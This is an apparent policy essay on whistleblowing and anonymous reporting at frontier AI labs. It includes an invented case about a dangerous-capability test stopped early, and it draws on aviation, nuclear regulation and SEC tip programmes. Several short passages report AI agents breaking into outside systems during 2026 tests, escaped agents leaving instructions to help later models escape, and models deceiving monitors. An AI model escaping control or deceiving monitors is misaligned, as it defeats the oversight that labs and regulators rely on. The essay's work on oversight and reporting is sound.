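The differences between the top three mean little. In July the Institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. Full marks for this would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. The scores also measure only what companies have written down or claimed. Meta's score more than doubled in eight months, but the Institute's reviewers thought Meta undermined its own policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

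All the labs scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. None publishes how many reports it receives or confirms, although Microsoft publishes both figures for its whole business. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and has informally shared some figures on the policy's use, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

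Several labs also send reports to people who may have made the decision at issue. Anthropic's December 2025 version sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, and complaints about that officer to the president. Both were co-founders. Meta's planned procedure would send all reports to its chief AI officer, among others, so an engineer who thinks that officer is rushing a release has little reason to use it.

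### Do staff know and trust these channels?

Nobody has published a proper survey on this. The Institute considers it best practice for a lab to survey staff anonymously and for at least 70% to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its index cites no such survey at any of the nine companies it covers.

AIWI has interviewed current and former lab employees. *Call on AI Companies*, its 2025 appeal for labs to publish their policies, reports that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no count, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity are probably warier than their colleagues.

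Some caution is reasonable. According to AIWI, three-quarters of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported inside their company, as had 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. Treating these different groups as one would make retaliation about six times as common among people who reported internally as among the rest. The real ratio could be quite different, but the direction makes sense because an employer cannot punish a report it never hears about.

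### One report from start to finish

In this invented case, a lab plans to release a model on Thursday 11 March 2027. On the evening of Monday 1 March, someone writes through its anonymous line: "The team stopped the cyberattack test early last week. The draft safety report says they completed it."

An outside firm runs the reporting line, so the lab receives each message without any technical trace of its sender. The sender gets a case number and a password, and can log in from a private phone.

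On Tuesday a compliance officer replies and promises to write again by Friday. She asks whether the author saw the test stop or heard about it, and which record would show it. She also asks the author to leave out anything that only a few people know. On Wednesday the author answers that the change is visible in the test schedule, but they have not seen the results and do not know why the team stopped. The lab now knows where to look, and that the author is not accusing anyone of hiding a bad result.

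The officer then decides how urgent the case is by asking how much harm could follow if the claim is true, and when it will be too late to prevent it. The release is eight days away, so the officer handles this case first. A similar claim about a model the lab has already withdrawn could wait two weeks. General deadlines are too slow here, since an update after 30 days would arrive on 31 March, nearly three weeks after the planned release.

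Sorting criticism also protects the people who have to respond to it. OpenAI has a separate email address where staff can tell top leaders about anything that slows their work, according to NDTV Profit's *Blocked At Work?*. It has led to improvements, including a trial of priority parking for people with long commutes. But a former team leader who had received "dozens" of these complaints said they were extremely disruptive, because everyone who sends one thinks their issue is the most important.

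The test team answers to the head of research, who wants the release to go out on time. The officer therefore gives the case to the head of internal audit and an engineer from another department who can read the logs. For this case, both report to the board's safety committee. Many labs would have to create such a role or hire someone from outside. The safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined had a median score of 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk.

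Between Thursday 4 March and Monday 8 March, the two investigators compare the test plan, the logs and the draft report. They request the records of every dangerous-capability test since January, so that the request does not reveal which one they doubt. They do not ask who has opened the test schedule, because that list could help someone find the author but would not show whether the team stopped the test.

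The plan had 400 tasks, and the lab's rules require extra safeguards if the model solves 10% of them, or 40. The team ran 240 tasks, then stopped because another project needed the computers. The model had solved 12. With 160 tasks left, the final score could have been anywhere from 12 to 172, or 3% to 43%. The investigators interview the team leader, who had assumed that the remaining tasks would not change the result. The claim is correct, and the test cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

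On Tuesday 9 March the safety committee postpones the release by a week and orders the team to finish the test. The model solves 20 of the remaining tasks, for a total of 32 out of 400, or 8%. The lab releases it on 18 March with a corrected report. The author was right about the test. The team leader was also right about the model, but nobody had good grounds for saying so until the test was complete.

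On 16 March the officer tells the author what the investigators found, what the lab has changed and how to appeal. Many anonymous reporters never log in again, so the lab also tells all staff that it found an incomplete test and that reports must now mention any test that ends early. The full board receives a written account on 31 March. In June, and again a year after the report, the officer asks through the line whether the author has suffered for making it, because the lab doesn't know who the author is and can't check for itself.

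Each step can fail in a way that the lab could detect if it kept the right records.

| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The line is broken, or staff have never heard of it | Trial messages go unanswered; whole departments never report anything |
| Acknowledge | The report sits in an inbox | The time to a first reply grows |
| Keep the line open | Questions seem designed to identify the author | Few anonymous reporters come back to answer |
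| Sort by severity | Everything is urgent, or nothing is | Cases about a release close after the release |
| Assign | Someone judges their own boss's decision | The investigator and the accused report to the same executive |
| Investigate | The inquiry turns into a leak hunt | Investigators ask who read a file before they ask whether it is accurate |
| Decide | The lab accepts the finding but changes nothing | Staff report the same fault again |
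| Answer | The author gets a sentence that would fit any case | Appeals rise, or the story reaches a reporter |
| Tell the board | Executives filter out bad news | Directors learn of a case from the press |

The decision step is especially weak at some labs, and even an excellent investigation achieves little if the executive who wanted the release can set its findings aside. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that reviews dangerous capabilities.

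### Criticism that names no breach

Now suppose a critic writes, "Our leaders talk about the mission all the time, but none of them can tell me what it means." The lab can't check this by repeating a test or comparing a rule with the logs. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it followed from good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That is sensible advice about a decision, but this critic is complaining that no leader can explain the aim behind the decisions.

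The lab can still answer the message without knowing who wrote it. A senior executive could write to all staff, state the complaint in its strongest form, concede what is true in it and explain the rest. The most convincing part would be an example of the company giving something up for its mission, such as a profitable product. If the leaders cannot find an example, the criticism is at least partly right.

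A lab can answer an argument in writing, but it should use an anonymous survey to check a claim about what "most of us" think. The survey could also test the complaint about the mission by giving executives and staff the same three hard cases, such as whether to release a model that would speed up medical research but also help some criminals, and asking what the mission requires. If 12 executives split evenly, they do not share an understanding of the mission, regardless of who sent the message.

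An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for groups of fewer than about ten people. The lab should also publish the response rate. If 1,200 of 4,000 employees respond and 840 of them agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, the lab meets the Institute's 70% standard. But those 840 people are only 21% of the staff, and the most frightened employees may not have trusted the survey enough to answer.

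If the critic's real objection is that the company's promises are vague, the best response is to make them more precise. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for being able to slow or pause AI development, but had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A lab could answer a complaint about this by naming the test result that would make it ask other companies to pause, and the person who would make the request.

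Anthropic had a chance to respond earlier to the fears Jacob Coxon made public when he resigned in September 2026. Huamani reports that one employee wrote in a staff group chat, "Jacob took the group chat public," and another wrote that Coxon had voiced what they had all been saying. Amodei published an essay four days later, and a reasoned public answer was the right kind of response. But staff had been sharing this worry before Coxon's posts, and an anonymous survey could have shown management how widespread it was before anyone felt the need to resign.

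### Evidence from other workplaces

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports from American listed companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They found that companies whose staff used the reporting system more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. In a 2018 summary of the research, they reported that a company one standard deviation above the average in reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. Executives who see a rise in reports as a sign of trouble may therefore be mistaken.

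This finding does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, since good managers might both encourage staff to speak and break fewer laws. Hotline reports also rarely concern complex technical risks, and a lab could reduce its lawsuits without making its models safer. Still, the finding is a good reason for a lab's board not to be reassured by a hotline that nobody uses.

A hotline may receive no reports because it doesn't work. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone number or a wrong email address. AI labs can test their own hotlines by sending a trial message every few months, at almost no cost.

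Aviation has the best-known system for learning from confidential reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

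NASA's reporting system for pilots is confidential, not anonymous. A pilot gives a name and phone number on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then return the strip and remove identifying details before sharing the lesson. The FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who filed one.

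AI labs could copy aviation's use of a neutral recipient for reports and its sharing of near misses. Models from several labs broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so a warning from the first lab could have helped the others. But a report of an unusual accident at one of five labs would be much harder to anonymize than a report from one of hundreds of thousands of pilots. Pilots also mostly report their own mistakes, which can spare them a penalty. An AI researcher who reports an executive's decision gets no similar benefit, and the report may contain trade secrets.

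The nuclear industry shows what it can take to repair a system that staff have stopped trusting. In the 1990s, engineers at the Millstone power station in Connecticut complained that managers had ignored their safety concerns and retaliated against people who raised them. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to write a plan for handling such concerns and to pay an independent organisation to oversee it. The oversight lasted until 1999. The owner had a strong incentive to cooperate because all three reactors were shut down and it needed the regulator's permission to restart them. An AI lab that ignores its staff faces no comparable loss of income, so it is less likely to accept an outside overseer with real power.

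### Does anonymity invite malice?

An anonymous reporting line lets someone damage a rival without risk. OpenAI can refuse to protect a person who knowingly lies, but it can't discipline someone it can't identify. Even sincere anonymous accusations can hurt a team, because people start to wonder which colleague wrote them. A researcher can clear up a misunderstanding in five minutes face to face, while an anonymous exchange may take days.

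These drawbacks are good reasons to make anonymity a fallback instead of the usual way to raise a concern. But an anonymous report that investigators cannot confirm is not necessarily malicious, and many are probably honest mistakes.

The lab can limit the damage from a false report by never punishing anyone on an anonymous person's word alone. In the invented case, the logs would have cleared the team leader if the test had been complete, whatever the author's motive. The accused should hear the allegation as soon as the investigators have secured the records, and should get a written statement if the investigators find nothing wrong.

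A lab that wants fewer anonymous reports can make it safer for people to give their names. If the total number of reports holds steady while the anonymous share falls, staff are probably becoming more confident. If both fall, staff may have given up on reporting.

Closing the anonymous line would not make frightened critics sign their names. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually go to the press only as a last resort. Most have already raised the problem informally, often more than once, and then tried an official channel without success. By the time they talk to a reporter, the lab has lost its chance to fix the problem quietly.

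## What should regulators, auditors and legislators do with anonymous reports?

An employee whose lab ignores a warning may take it to a regulator, an outside auditor or a legislator. A regulator can often force a company to hand over records, and it can hear from employees without their managers finding out. But it starts out knowing much less about the lab than the lab's own staff do. If someone reports anonymously that a team stopped a test early, a compliance officer at the lab can check the test schedule the same afternoon. A regulator has to work out which record to request, obtain it and find someone who can interpret it.

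Overseers may not have staff who can assess an anonymous report. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an unnamed member of Congress, the senior Democrat on one House committee, after Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone. The member said "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth if a new select committee could do that work. Sharing scarce experts through one committee makes sense, but until it exists, a tip may reach staff who don't know what to ask. The same member thought Jacob Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. An insider who wants help from a legislator like this should probably report a specific failed safeguard rather than make a prediction.

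### What moved thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what would lead people to report to a whistleblower office for AI, a public body that receives and investigates reports from the whole industry. They drew 30 cases at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing. Because whistleblowers have a reason to present their motives as noble, the researchers compared several people's accounts and preferred to leave a field blank if they might fill it in wrongly.

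Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker think the number is low mainly because famous cases tend to have a named hero, and perhaps because stress impaired people's judgement. More than half of the reports to company hotlines are anonymous, and that share is a better guide to what an AI office should expect.

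At least 26 of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive, so an overseer shouldn't dismiss a tip just because its author is angry with the company. At least 17 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 of them, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

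Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. The company may therefore already have a complaint on file when a regulator receives a tip. The regulator could ask the company for every complaint about the subject, so that the request doesn't point to one person.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
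2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it before anyone complains.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with good computer security.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
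8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people on how to report and whether they have reasonable cause.

The 30 cases support some of these recommendations better than others. Only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards rests mostly on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's own programme. The sample includes only reports that succeeded, so it can't show whether anonymity or money makes success more likely. It is also small, and about three-quarters of the cases were American. The finding that people often act for moral reasons is more credible because other studies, including one of whistleblowers in the drug industry, found the same.

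### Tips and rewards at the SEC

The SEC runs the best-known programme of this kind. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. People can send tips anonymously, but anonymous sources need a lawyer to qualify for a reward. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that the source signs a form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who submits the information. Investigators can then send questions to the lawyer.

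*How to File Claims Anonymously As An SEC Whistleblower*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says the SEC can require a whistleblower's name once they claim a reward. The SEC also warns that a court case may force it to reveal a source. When it announces a reward, it removes the name of the case and the percentage it paid, because either could help identify the recipient.

SEC staff look at every tip and forward the most promising ones. They are more likely to forward a tip that names the people involved, gives examples of particular transactions or points to documents that aren't public. An AI regulator could similarly ask people who send reports to name the model, the date of the test and the record that would show the problem.

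| Fiscal year | Tips | From the same two people | From everyone else | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | About $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | Over $60 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Over $158 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come mostly from Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, those for 2025 from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and those for 2026 from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. Two people accounted for all the growth in tips in 2024, but in 2025 everyone else sent about 4,000 more than the year before. In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026), Jarvis reports that lawyers say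 AI is causing a surge of tips, and some of these may become strong cases.

The SEC rewarded 48 people in 2025, but more tips than that may have been useful. Rewards often come years after the tip, and many useful tips lead to a small penalty or none.

Copying the SEC's percentages would work badly for some AI laws. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward for reporting one violation would be at most $300,000, little more than half of what a typical Anthropic engineer reportedly earns in a year. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share unless the penalties are very big. The EU's fines could be big enough, since 10% of a $1 billion fine would be $100 million, but the EU doesn't pay rewards for reports about AI. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law would get nothing anywhere, because there would be no penalty to share.

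### The EU's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report in any official EU language without giving a name. The system encrypts the report and lets the sender return to read updates and answer questions, so the office can follow up without learning who they are.

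This is quicker and cheaper than hiring a lawyer, but it leaves the office unsure whether the author works at the lab. The office could ask a question that an employee could easily answer, or invite the author to have a lawyer confirm their job. Contact also depends on the author coming back, and most anonymous users of company hotlines don't. The office should therefore ask in the first form how the author knows, which record would prove it and when it will be too late to act.

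### Interviewing staff

An auditor inside a lab can look for problems without waiting for a tip. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an outside organisation checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Interviews with staff can show how daily practice compares with the procedures set out in board minutes and process documents, and employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

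Homewood and colleagues point out that employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing. Confidentiality agreements can leave them unsure what they may say, and an admission that the company knew about a danger could be used against it in court. Most of a lab's staff also have a financial reason to hold back, because they gain when the share price rises. The paper cites research in which employees were dishonest as a group when they shared a reward.

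Homewood and colleagues propose private interviews, anonymous surveys and strong protection against retaliation. Managers should also explain what the confidentiality agreements allow and what they expect staff to tell the reviewer. These measures are sensible, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher whose job included talking to METR. The paper also suggests bonuses for compliance, which are riskier. Giving everyone a bonus when the lab passes its review gives them all a reason to hide a failure. A bonus for finding and fixing problems would be safer.

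A private interview can still expose someone if the reviewer talks to only a few people. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking 40 people the same questions. If the reviewer then finds the test log, they can cite it in the report and leave out the interviews.

Few organisations have all the skills such a review needs. Big accounting firms know how to conduct reviews but have little experience of advanced AI, while evaluators such as METR understand advanced AI but have little experience of conducting reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that they could work together. But the lab normally pays for the review, so the reviewer has a reason to be lenient to keep the lab as a client. Choosing a reviewer that sells the lab nothing else would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

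### Reports that wait for a second witness

Some employees would speak up if a colleague did too, but don't want to go first. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an escrow for such cases, including sexual harassment. A person gives a sealed report to a neutral holder, who passes it on only if someone else files a matching one.

Suppose Priya and Tom both know that their lab removed a bad result from a safety report. Priya files a sealed report on 1 March, and nothing happens. Tom files his on 20 March. The holder finds the match and sends both reports to the regulator together, so neither has to accuse the lab alone. Since neither could read the other's report, their agreement is also good evidence, as long as they hadn't discussed the removed result beforehand.

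But if the lab released the model on 10 March, the regulator heard too late. If only Priya had seen the bad result, her report would have stayed sealed. An escrow works best when many people know about a problem. In this invented example, each witness has a 10% chance of reporting alone and a 40% chance of filing a sealed report.

| Witnesses | Chance that someone reports directly | Chance that the escrow finds a match |
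|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |

When a problem has only one or two witnesses, the regulator is more likely to hear about it if they have to report directly than if they can use an escrow. Many of a lab's most serious secrets may have only a few witnesses, so an escrow should supplement direct reporting. Priya could also choose a date, such as a week before the planned release, when the escrow holder would forward her report even if no one else had filed a matching one.

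Matching reports is harder for safety problems than for harassment, where two people can name the same man. One engineer might write that a test ended early and another that a safety report is misleading, without either realising they mean the same event. The form could ask everyone for the model, the test and the approximate date. A manager might file a fake report to find out whether anyone has complained, so the holder should verify each reporter's identity and send matches only to the regulator.

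### From a tip to a formal inquiry

An overseer can start with cheap steps and take more intrusive ones as the evidence improves.

| Step | What justifies it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log the tip | Any clear claim about a lab | A thief or a careless official exposes the source |
| Ask the company a question | A specific claim that would matter if true | The wording reveals who complained |
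| Demand documents | A confirmed detail, a second independent source or an evasive answer | The lab sends thousands of pages that nobody can interpret |
| Open a formal inquiry | Records or first-hand testimony that point to a breach or a serious danger | The news damages a company that did nothing wrong |
| Hold a hearing | Enough facts to ask precise questions, or a policy choice that the public should hear debated | Witnesses lose their anonymity, or give speeches |

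Logging a weak tip is worthwhile because a later one may confirm it. If an overseer worries that records will disappear, it can order the lab to preserve them before asking about them. An overseer can also skip a step when the possible harm is great and time is short. For example, one credible tip about a release planned for Thursday may justify demanding the test logs on Monday.

The SEC has similar stages. Its staff can open a "matter under inquiry", an informal look at whether a case deserves more resources, before a full investigation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Revises Enforcement Manual for the First Time Since 2017*. They need a formal order to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. The law firm McGuireWoods says the enforcement director could approve these orders from 2009, but since March 2025 the commissioners have had to approve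 them.

Requiring the commissioners' approval protects companies from broad demands based on a weak tip. But the same rule would be a poor one for an AI regulator if a company could release a dangerous model before the vote. The regulator could let its staff demand the records of a single test and require a vote for anything broader.

### What lawmakers did after the Axios report

The day after the Axios report of 24 November 2026 on unreleased models, several senators demanded action. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reports that Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year. Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause the development of advanced AI.

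The report had many sources, and the companies apparently hadn't said whether their models had deceived monitors. That was easily enough to justify demanding the test records. Kelly's proposal also makes sense whether or not the sources were right, because examiners would help to find out. A pause would be far more disruptive, and anonymous sources alone can't justify it.

In summer 2026, House Democrats sent the labs written questions about their escaped agents, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape. They cited press reports that OpenAI had run earlier tests with monitoring disconnected, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. OpenAI's reply left out the warnings about monitoring that two of its employees had reportedly given executives. The Democrats could only ask, because they were in the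 minority, and minority members of the House can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

New York's city council got further because it could issue subpoenas. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to testify on 5 October only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Representatives of the three companies and Meta answered questions under oath, though none could say how likely a catastrophe was. RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, stayed away despite a subpoena. Subpoenas therefore achieve little unless someone enforces them.

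The researchers Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner (formerly of Google DeepMind) also warned the council about the risks. All three gave their names, and all had already left their labs. A public hearing is much less likely to attract a current employee who has seen an unreleased model and wants to keep their job.

Representative Greg Casar wanted Americans to hear directly from the employees who spoke to Axios. Closed testimony would be a more realistic start. A committee could check where each witness works, put them under oath and ask whether they had read the test logs or heard about them from a colleague. For example, after questioning 12 witnesses separately, it might report that seven had read the logs themselves and that the logs came from three different tests. It could then demand those logs from the lab.

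Congress already uses closed sessions for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified meetings in April 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Hearing from employees without their managers present would let the committee compare their accounts with those of the companies.

Closed testimony has two drawbacks: the public has to trust the committee's summary, and a leak could expose both a witness and a trade secret. The two parties on the committee could reduce the first problem by agreeing on the summary or each publishing their own. Witnesses could testify by video from a lawyer's office, so that nobody notices a trip to Washington. The committee would also need at least one person who understands the tests. Whether labs should stop training new models should be debated in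 a public hearing, because the answer depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas once they take control of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings. They also describe the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who already knew a lab's systems could check a tip almost as fast as the lab itself. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

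### Overload, false reports and leaks

Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people sort through the SEC's tips. If 40 people shared 27,000 tips a year, each would read nearly three every working day, on top of any follow-up. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for rewards, and it banned five in 2025, but a ban won't deter someone who doesn't care about the money. An AI office could group messages from the same sender or with nearly the same text before a specialist reviews them.

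Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to punishment. A regulator that believes too many false tips can make labs less safe, because punishing honest labs weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a lab can gain $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the fine is $50 million. If the regulator punishes 40% of labs that cheat and 5% of honest ones, cheating adds 35 percentage points to the risk of a fine. That is an expected cost of $17.5 million, which exceeds the gain, so the lab does better by running the test. If false tips lead the regulator to punish 25% of honest labs, cheating adds only 15 points, or $7.5 million, and the lab does better by skipping the test.

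An overseer can also leak information. Homewood and colleagues describe someone who found a weakness during a security review of cloud storage at the bank Capital One and later used it to reach customers' data. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files each one opens, limiting each person to the files they need and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A regulator should take the same precautions with tips, since a list of a lab's internal critics would be valuable to the lab and perhaps to a foreign spy.

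A competitor might send a false tip to delay a rival's model or learn how it works. Refusing all tips from competitors would still be a mistake, because outsiders sometimes have useful information. About 38% of the people the SEC rewarded in 2024 were outsiders, a group that can include competitors and investors, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The regulator can protect the accused lab by not delaying a release solely because of an unchecked tip, unless the danger is extreme, and by not sharing the lab's answers with the person who complained. It can tell an anonymous source that it has finished checking and whether it found a problem, without revealing how the model works.
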